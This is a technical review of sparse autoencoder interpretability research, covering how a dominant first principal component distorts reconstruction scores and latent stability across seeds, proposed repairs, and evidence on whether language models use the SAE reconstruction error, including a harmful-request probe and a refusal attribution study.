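### How a few tokens dominate the variance

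Suppose a share p of all tokens lies at distance s from the others along one direction. The variance along that direction is then p(1 − p)s², so if s is large enough, even a tiny p makes this direction PC1.

Suppose the total variance outside PC1 is 1. If 1.4% of tokens lie 47 units away from the others along PC1, the variance along PC1 is 0.014 × 0.986 × 47², or about 30, which is 97% of the total. These proportions match GPT-2, where 1.4% of tokens have very long activations and PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance.

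In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of this variance comes from the first token of each text. Without that token, PC1's share falls from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama. In Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, later tokens also have massive activations, and the share stays at 92% in Pythia and 99.7% in Qwen. A direction can therefore hold nearly all the variance even though its value is almost the same on most tokens.

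### The error outside PC1

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents per token and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They used 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and usually five seeds per model. To score reconstruction outside PC1, they removed the PC1 component from both the activation and the error and then calculated the FVU. They call the result the content FVU. With w₁ for PC1's share of the variance, the usual score splits exactly into two parts:

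total FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (content FVU)

In their SAEs, less than 0.3% of the error lay along PC1, so the first term is negligible. This leaves

content FVU ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w₁)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the total variance (w₁), so an SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would already explain 99.89%. The SAEs explained 99.96% and left 0.037% unexplained. Because only 0.112% of the variance lies outside PC1, the total FVU understates the content FVU by a factor of 1/0.00112, or about 890, and the unexplained 0.037% equals 33% of the variance outside PC1.

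| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs have by far the lowest total FVU in the table and the highest content FVU. Ranking SAEs from different models by total FVU can therefore give the wrong order.

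### Endlessly many exact codes

PC1 is a single direction, so it might seem that an SAE has only one way to represent it. Delisle and Tan prove that a TopK SAE has infinitely many. Take a signal av, where v is a unit vector and the strength a can be positive or negative. The obvious code is an antipodal pair along v and −v. Their alternative uses four latents. Choose any unit vector u perpendicular to v and any angle θ between 0° and 90°, and let the latents point along

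d₊ = (cos θ)v + (sin θ)u

d₋ = (cos θ)v − (sin θ)u

and the two opposite directions, −d₊ and −d₋.

At θ = 60°, cos θ is 0.5 and sin θ is about 0.87. For a = 10, the latents d₊ and d₋ each fire with strength 10:

10(0.5v + 0.87u) + 10(0.5v − 0.87u) = 10v

The components along u cancel, and the reconstruction is exact. For a = −10, the other two latents do the same. Two latents are active at a time, which fits any TopK budget of at least two, and the loss is zero for every choice of u and θ.

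A second SAE might use a direction u′ perpendicular to both v and u. At θ = 60°, its latents would have cosine similarities of 0.25 or −0.25 with those of the first SAE. The usual cutoff for a match is 0.7, so none of the four latents would match, although both SAEs reconstruct the same signal perfectly.

The latents differ here because each has a component outside the signal's direction, which other latents cancel. Rotated axes could explain why other dense latents vary between seeds, but they can't explain this difference because the signal has only one direction.

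The cancellation also distorts measures of a latent's importance. In the example, removing d₊ alone leaves a squared error of 100, the same as removing the whole signal. Three quarters of that error lies along u, a direction unrelated to the signal. At θ = 80°, removing one latent leaves a squared error of about 830, over eight times as much as removing both active latents.

The proof covers only an isolated signal, but real activations contain much else. Delisle and Tan also retrained only a broad group of PC1-aligned latents, from 40 random starting points across eight models. None of these runs came within 1% of the original group's reconstruction error after the same amount of further training. The latents for PC1 in a trained SAE evidently depend on the rest of the dictionary, so one set can't simply replace another.

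### Different seeds, different tiles

To rank latents by importance, Delisle and Tan set each latent to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model predicted text. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. In Qwen 2.5 7B and three of the Pythia models, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart.

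Grouping latents by the squared cosine of their angle with PC1 traced the mismatch to those with intermediate values, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Tiles recurred at most 2.6% of the time, while latents with almost no alignment recurred at the normal rate. Each SAE had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents. Latents with a squared cosine of at least 0.6 recurred in every run, but five of the ten models had none.

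The tiles seem to cancel one another, as in the four-direction example. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, removing only the part of each top latent's contribution outside PC1 did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, even though PC1 stayed fully reconstructed.

The apparent size of the mismatch depends on how importance is measured. In GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recur rises from 5.5% to 70% if the ranking ignores predictions at the first token. It rises to 83% if the measure replaces a latent's nonzero values with other nonzero values of the same latent instead of zero. The low share in GPT-2 is therefore largely due to what happens at the first token when a latent is set to zero. In Pythia 1.4B, the same replacement raises the share only to 27.5%.

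Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-2, where stable latents contributed more than unstable ones to both reconstruction and prediction. The two results are compatible because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of each kind, and around 65 tiles would make up only about 4% of the 1,600 unstable latents in one of their SAEs. They also standardised the activations before training, which may have weakened PC1. Delisle and Tan likewise found that, across whole dictionaries, more important latents recur slightly more often, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

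The latents that tile PC1 aren't always dense. In GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 latents active on a token with massive activations are at least slightly aligned with PC1, but on an ordinary token only about three are. By these figures, the average PC1-aligned latent fires on 5% to 6% of tokens. In Qwen, about 27 PC1-aligned latents are active on an ordinary token, and the average one fires on roughly a quarter of all tokens.

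Preprocessing probably explains part of the density in Qwen. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean activation before training. Massive activations pull the mean along PC1, so the subtraction gives every ordinary token a nearly constant offset in the opposite direction. Based on the published errors and variance shares, the offset is about 280 in Qwen, four times the typical length of the part of an activation outside PC1. In GPT-2, the offset is only two thirds of the corresponding length. The decoder's constant vector could absorb the offset in principle, but at the learning rate used, each entry could move by only about 6 during training. The offset is concentrated in a few dimensions, where the entries would have to move much further, so the latents have to represent it instead.

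### Penalising strength

With an L1 penalty, exact codes are no longer equally good. In the example with a = 10 and θ = 60°, the two active strengths add to 20, while a single latent along v needs a strength of only 10. In general, the sum is |a|/cos θ, which is smallest when the latents point along the signal.

Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At a weight of 0.3, the share of top-50 latents that recurred between seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents hardly changed (64.0 to 63.5), and the content FVU fell slightly, from 13.94% to 13.87%, so the original scatter had not made reconstruction more accurate.

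But the penalty did not merge the tiles into one clean latent. The number of latents with intermediate alignment rose from about 65 to 1,307, and the share of them that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. This fits Dorrell's argument that an L1 penalty favours latents aligned with whole activations. Such latents would combine PC1 with other content, and training with different seeds would produce the same combinations. Consistent with this, matched latents from different seeds became much more similar outside PC1 too.

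The penalty weight needs to be chosen carefully. In another GPT-2 experiment with clipped gradients, the same weight of 0.3 left almost no latents active, and the autoencoder reconstructed nothing outside PC1.

Comparing SAE designs supports the same explanation. In all eight models tested, 95% to 100% of the top-50 latents recurred in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. In the models that PC1 dominates, far fewer recurred in TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, whose sparsity rules don't penalize how strongly a latent fires. In Gated SAEs, where the L1 penalty doesn't apply to activation strength, only 11% of the top latents for GPT-2 recurred. Adding a penalty on activation strength raised this to 98%.

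### Taking PC1 out

PC1 bypass is a more direct repair. Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This resembles the dense channel of Deng and colleagues, but with one dimension instead of 24. For existing SAEs, Delisle and Tan propose a simpler correction, which is to exclude from the importance ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This post-hoc exclusion drops 0.7% to 3.9% of the live latents and changes nothing else.

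| Model | Top-50 latents that recur, standard SAE | After post-hoc exclusion | With PC1 bypass | Fall in content FVU with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

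Bypass lowers the content FVU partly because, without it, tokens with massive activations use nearly their whole budget on PC1. These tokens are rare, so the gain is small in most models. In Qwen, they make up 1.9% of the tokens but account for two thirds of the improvement. The PC1 coefficient is an extra number per token, but counting it toward the budget of 64 leaves 68% to 80% of the gain in three models and 99% in Qwen. With bypass, replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions also harms its predictions 44% less.

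The corrected rankings also select more useful latents in some models. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. In Pythia 1.4B, these edits never succeeded with the standard ranking, but succeeded in 32% of cases with post-hoc exclusion and 38% with bypass. In Gemma 2 2B, about 64% succeeded with every ranking. Automatic interpretability scores for the top latents rose in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

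Neither repair solves seed dependence in general. With bypass, between 44% and 68% of all latents in the dictionary recur across seeds, about the same range as before.

Starting one latent along PC1 gives a less favourable result. In GPT-2, it reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 recurrence from 5.5% to 68%, but content FVU rose from 14.9% to 16.5% and many more latents died. TopK training can therefore produce a single clean latent for PC1, though the resulting SAE won't necessarily reconstruct the rest well. Doubling the width with ordinary starting weights left the number of tiles at 64, so more latents alone don't help.

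### Whitening

Whitening rescales the activations so that PC1 has the same variance as every other principal component. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on whitened activations from Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They reversed the rescaling before measuring reconstruction.

Single latents became better at identifying concepts, with average accuracy rising from about 75% to 81% for both designs. Scores on two tests of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept improved strongly for ReLU SAEs but not significantly for TopK SAEs. Explained variance fell by about 5%, from 83.7% to 79.4% for TopK. Saraswatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may make the SAE use capacity on directions that contain only noise.

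Part of the lost variance probably lies along PC1. When Delisle and Tan whitened Gemma 2 2B activations, the total error rose by 12% but the content error rose by only 1%, so about nine tenths of the extra error was on PC1. In Qwen, with 64 coefficients per token, whitening cut the content error by 39% and bypass cut it by 38%. But whitening more than doubled the total error, while bypass reduced it.

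Whitening's gains in identifying concepts probably don't come from PC1 alone. On a different set of tasks, bypass changed the accuracy of single-latent classifiers by −2.6 to +1.8 percentage points, with no consistent gain. Rescaling the other principal components may matter more.

### A real direction with an arbitrary code

Two measurements made without an SAE show that the direction is a property of the language model. In layer 6 of Pythia 160M, PC1 explains 92% of the variance, compared with about 4% in the same architecture with random weights. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of Qwen's activations with its average, the prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

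The scattered latents, by contrast, come from the objective. Plain TopK training on the same GPT-2 activations produces different top latents with every seed, but adding a small penalty on strength makes them nearly the same across seeds. Both explanations are correct for PC1. The direction is real and lies outside the sparse model, and training causes the strange latents.

A frequency penalty would be the wrong remedy for such latents, because the average PC1-aligned latent in GPT-2 already fires on fewer than 10% of tokens. The tiles are scattered because the objective does not depend on strength.

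The tiles also complicate the experiment in which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* deleted the span of the dense latents. If some of those latents were tiles, the deleted span also included the directions in which they cancel, which may not be dense. This is less of a concern for Gemma 2 2B, the model in that experiment, than it would be for Qwen.

### What PC1 doesn't explain

The Gemma 2 models barely show the effect. PC1 accounts for less of their variance, and 87% to 92% of their top-50 latents recur without any repair. The effect also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top latents recur in standard SAEs.

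Removing PC1, the dominant dense direction, evidently leaves most of the reconstruction error in place. Standard SAEs left between about 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained, and bypass SAEs still left 11% to 28%. These SAEs are small and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger SAEs trained on more data could leave less unexplained.

The usual published scores are also less distorted than the Qwen scores. Delisle and Tan compared total and content FVU in 44 released SAEs. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the median ratios of content to total FVU were only 1.02 to 1.05. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each activation before encoding it, and without that normalisation the ratio for one of them would be 10.9. For the Gemma and Llama SAEs, the comparison left out start tokens, where many massive activations occur. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a Llama Scope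 SAE with 128,000 latents left 31.8% of the total variance and 32.5% of the content variance unexplained.

The ratio is higher than the medians in the middle layers of Gemma 2, at 1.25 for the 2B model and 1.56 for the 9B model. In Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio is 2.1. One SAE for layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B leaves 12% of the total variance unexplained but 27% of the content variance.

Correcting for PC1 therefore makes the unexplained share larger. As long as the SAEs reconstruct PC1 well, the correction leaves the shape of the scaling curves unchanged, including the bend, because it multiplies every point by the same factor, 1/(1 − w₁), which depends on the activations and not on the width of the SAE. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the ratio is 1.56 for SAEs with 16,000 latents and for those with 128,000. If that ratio also holds at layer 20, the floor of 0.186 extrapolated there would be about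 0.29 outside PC1.

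## Whether the language model uses what the sparse code leaves out

A large reconstruction error would matter little if the language model didn't use it. The simplest test is to remove the error. Researchers run the model on some text, replace the activation x at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and run the later layers on x̂. If those layers didn't use the error, the model's predictions would stay the same.

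The predictions change in nearly every such test, but that alone doesn't establish what the error is. The error *carries information* if something about the text can be inferred from it. The model *uses* the error if later layers respond to that information. The error is *dense* if it consists of components present on a large share of tokens. An error can carry information that the model doesn't use, and a model can depend heavily on an error that contains only rare features.

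### The cost of running a model on reconstructions

When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Part of this increase comes from the SAE's unfinished training.

An older score measures how much of the loss increase from setting the whole activation to zero the SAE avoids. The same SAE gets an almost perfect 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor SAE scores well. For example, if zeroing raised a model's loss from 2 to 10, a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.14.

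Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of active latents, the extra loss follows a clean power law in the squared reconstruction error. However, TopK SAEs added less loss than other designs with the same squared error, so the extra loss depends on what the error contains as well as its size.

This test shows that swapping x for x̂ disrupts the model, but not that the model uses what x̂ leaves out. The disruption could also come from content that x̂ adds, such as the contribution of a latent that fires when its feature is absent.

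### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Engels and colleagues credit Wes Gurnee with the 2024 finding that SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee used SAEs with about 25,000 latents and replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with either its reconstruction or a random point as far from the original as the reconstruction was. He measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

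For the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Nor did errors accumulating across tokens, since the gap persisted when only one token's activation was replaced. On many tokens, the reconstruction was about as harmful as a typical random point, but on others it was far worse.

The random points may have been too easy a comparison. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions, but activations vary mostly along a much smaller number of them. Suppose that 100 directions hold 90% of the variance and that the later layers respond only to those. An evenly spread error has 13% of its squared length in those directions, while an error distributed like the activations has 90%. For small errors, KL divergence grows in proportion to this squared length, so the second error would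 raise it about seven times as much, which is more than enough to produce the observed gap.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2 is much less sensitive to evenly spread directions than to directions with the mean and covariance of real activations. They didn't test SAE errors. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. It moved an activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original activation and so does extra damage.

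Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching covariance. Against this baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, they caused nearly the same KL divergence as the random differences, but the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues say the replies show that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the result.

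The new baseline may also be slightly biased for or against SAEs, depending on what one wants to compare. An SAE that omits part of an activation subtracts something from the original, but Lee and Heimersheim deliberately excluded such subtraction from their baseline. A fully matched baseline would have to subtract an equally large part of the same activation.

Even if the gap vanished, the errors would still be harmful. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is also a sum of features, some with negative signs. SAE errors that do as much damage as such differences are therefore as disruptive as ordinary content of the same size. This rules out evenly spread noise as the main part of the error, but not noise with the same covariance as the activations.

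The same experiments show that variance is a poor measure of what the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim included end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. When they rescaled the errors at layer 6, KL divergence stayed low up to an error length of around 50, which is over half the average distance between two real activations. An SAE can evidently leave out a lot of variance without changing the next prediction much, if its training selects what to leave out.

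### Putting part of the error back

Engels and colleagues tested the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, using SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They added one part at a time back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the extra loss disappeared. Each part recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more. The model's predictions therefore depend on both parts.

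The result for the nonlinear error is easy to overinterpret. With Px for the linear error, and leaving out the constant terms, adding the nonlinear error to the reconstruction gives

x̂ + (x − x̂ − Px) = x − Px

The SAE's output cancels out, so the model receives a linear function of its own activation. The improvement shows that undoing the SAE's nonlinear mistakes helps, but it isn't evidence that the model computes with nonlinear structure the SAE failed to represent.

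The model can also respond to what the SAE leaves out without benefiting from it. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions led to better predictions than the original activations did. Adding back the part of the error perpendicular to the locally prediction-relevant direction raised the loss by 0.33, so that part clearly affected the output. Whether the loss rises or falls therefore shows whether the information helped, but a model can use information even when it makes a particular prediction worse.

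### Error nodes in a grammar circuit

Deleting the whole error can't show what information in it the model uses. Circuit studies are more specific because they trace how a model reaches one answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows the usual procedure of writing the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term and holding that term fixed while changing the latents. Including the error term keeps the model's output on the original text exactly the same, but it also adds an *error node* to the circuit, a part that nobody can interpret.

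A research team studied these nodes in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs and a grammar task. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should prefer "go" to "goes", although the nearest noun isn't the subject. The team used a faithfulness score that is 1 when the model prefers the correct verb as strongly as usual, and 0 when its preference is the same as with every node replaced by its average. They kept only prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb, because a weak preference makes the score's denominator close to zero.

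Replacing the residual stream's error nodes at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers, lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The later latents were evidently hard to compute without something in the earlier errors.

The damage depended on how many layers the team changed. Removing the errors from a few neighbouring early layers left faithfulness between about 0.8 and 1, while removing them from layers 11 to 18 reduced it to about 0.3. The model may recompute what it loses at one layer, or several layers' errors may contain the same information.

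The team suspected that the errors contained unfinished features, which the model builds over several layers and an SAE detects only near the end. The errors could also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, though it would be odd for a dozen SAEs in a row to miss something as common as whether a noun is singular or plural.

A commenter proposed a less interesting explanation, that the nonlinear error might carry no information about the verb and only keep the activation within its normal range. Without it, the later layers would receive unusual inputs and fail to compute their usual features. The commenter suggested restoring the linear and nonlinear parts separately, which the team had not done.

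Another of the team's results counts against this explanation. They took the error from a prompt whose subject differed in number, such as "The girl" instead of "The girls", and inserted it into the model's activations on the original prompt. This pushed the model towards the verb that fits the other subject. An error that only kept activations in their normal range would not favour one verb, so the error must contain information about the prompt that the later layers use. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection, though both effects could be present.

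This swap is the clearest evidence that a model uses what an SAE leaves out, but it doesn't show that the dictionary lacks a feature for plural subjects. If a latent for plural subjects fired too weakly, the shortfall would end up in the error, and swapping the error would have the same effect.

### How much influence starts at error nodes

The most direct measurements from 2026 come from transcoders rather than SAEs. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3 8B and built attribution graphs for 100 prompts. These graphs show how strongly each active latent and each error node directly affects later latents and the predicted token.

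To calculate the total influence, they took the absolute value of every direct effect and rescaled the effects entering each node to add up to 1. They then followed all paths backwards from the predicted token. Every path starts either at a token of the prompt or at an error node. The replacement score is the share that starts at prompt tokens, so the rest starts at error nodes:

| Transcoder | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Influence that starts at error nodes | Average direct input from error nodes |
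|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.1% | 10.3% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 42.3% | 10.6% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 42.2% | 11.1% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% |

The values in the last column, which weights each node by its influence on the predicted token, are much smaller because they cover only one step. If every node on a path receives 10% of its input from errors, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence is free of errors after five steps, so about 40% traces back to them even though 90% of each node's input is explained.

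But these percentages don't measure how much the model depends on the errors. Two error effects that cancel each other still count in full, because the calculation uses absolute values. The percentages also depend on the number of active latents. The JumpReLU transcoder left more variance unexplained than Per-Layer TopK, yet a smaller share of its influence came from errors, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents.

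Other work points to the same limitation. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose with the length of a conversation, and the paper does not establish why. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's MLP neurons gets a replacement score of 1. Such a graph leaves nothing out, so it has no error nodes, but it lacks the sparsity that transcoders are meant to provide.

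Some of the influence of error nodes may come from the SAE itself. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single latents to zero in TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M and found that the set of active latents in the next layer's SAE changed in 84% of cases. A latent that enters this set jumps from zero to near the cutoff, even if the model's activation has barely changed. Together, the latents entering and leaving the set changed the reconstruction by more than the model's activation changed.

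The reconstruction and the error always add up to the activation, so if the activation moves by 1 unit in some direction and the reconstruction moves by 3, the error must move by −2. In an attribution graph, that −2 would look like a signal passing through the error, but it only corrects the SAE's overshoot. Restoring the error would improve predictions in this case without revealing anything that the model represents separately.

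### A safety probe and an unexplained refusal

Information missing from the sparse code can matter in practice even if it hardly affects average loss. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect harmful requests from activations at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They tested generalisation on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Even on these, a probe on the original activations had an AUROC above 0.999, meaning it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time.

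Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar kinds of prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new datasets and jailbreaks. If the 0.048 difference is also in AUROC, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the difference to 0.039, which suggests that part of the loss came from features that were rare in the original training data.

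So the reconstruction loses or distorts information that a probe can read from the activation. This doesn't show that Gemma itself uses that information to recognise harmful requests. Probing the error directly has the same limitation, and the results can depend on the method. In the Gemma 2 2B project, probes on the error at first seemed more accurate than probes on the full activation, but with a better method of fitting the probes, those on the full activation were more accurate.

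Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey at Anthropic examined why Claude Haiku refused a prompt that spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one. The attribution graph contained latents for bombs and for harmful requests. The bomb latent couldn't explain the refusal by itself, because it fired more strongly on a harmless question that Claude was willing to answer. When Chen and Lindsey traced the early harmful-request latents further back, they found mostly error nodes.

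The graph was still useful because it gave little weight to the word "make", and Claude did also refuse when Chen and Lindsey changed the request to *detecting* a bomb. But the graph didn't show why Claude refused. They speculated that the spelled-out word resembled jailbreaks from training, but found no latent for obscured text that would confirm this. The errors probably contributed to the refusal, but no experiment tested this by changing them.

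### Whether the used part is dense

A missing latent for obscured text would activate rarely, as would many of the features that chat training adds to an SAE, so both examples can be explained without dense structure. The results of the loss tests can be too, since deleting enough rare features would also raise the loss on nearly every token.

There is good evidence that models use some dense components, such as the first principal component and the directions that regulate confidence. But SAEs represent these with latents, so they are part of the reconstruction, and we can infer little about the error from their importance.

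The commenter on the grammar circuit suggested how dense content could still remain in what the sparse code leaves out. Representing a subspace with several dimensions but little variance would take up several latents and reduce the squared error only slightly, so training would do little to make an SAE represent it. The model could still use the subspace, because later layers can amplify a weak signal.

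The swap between singular and plural prompts could test this idea. One would find the few directions that account for most of the linear error across ordinary text and swap only the part of the error that lies along them. As a control, one would swap an equally large part of the remaining error. If the model uses a dense subspace that the SAE leaves out, swapping along the same few directions should change its answers on many unrelated tasks. If it uses missing rare features, each task should depend on different directions.
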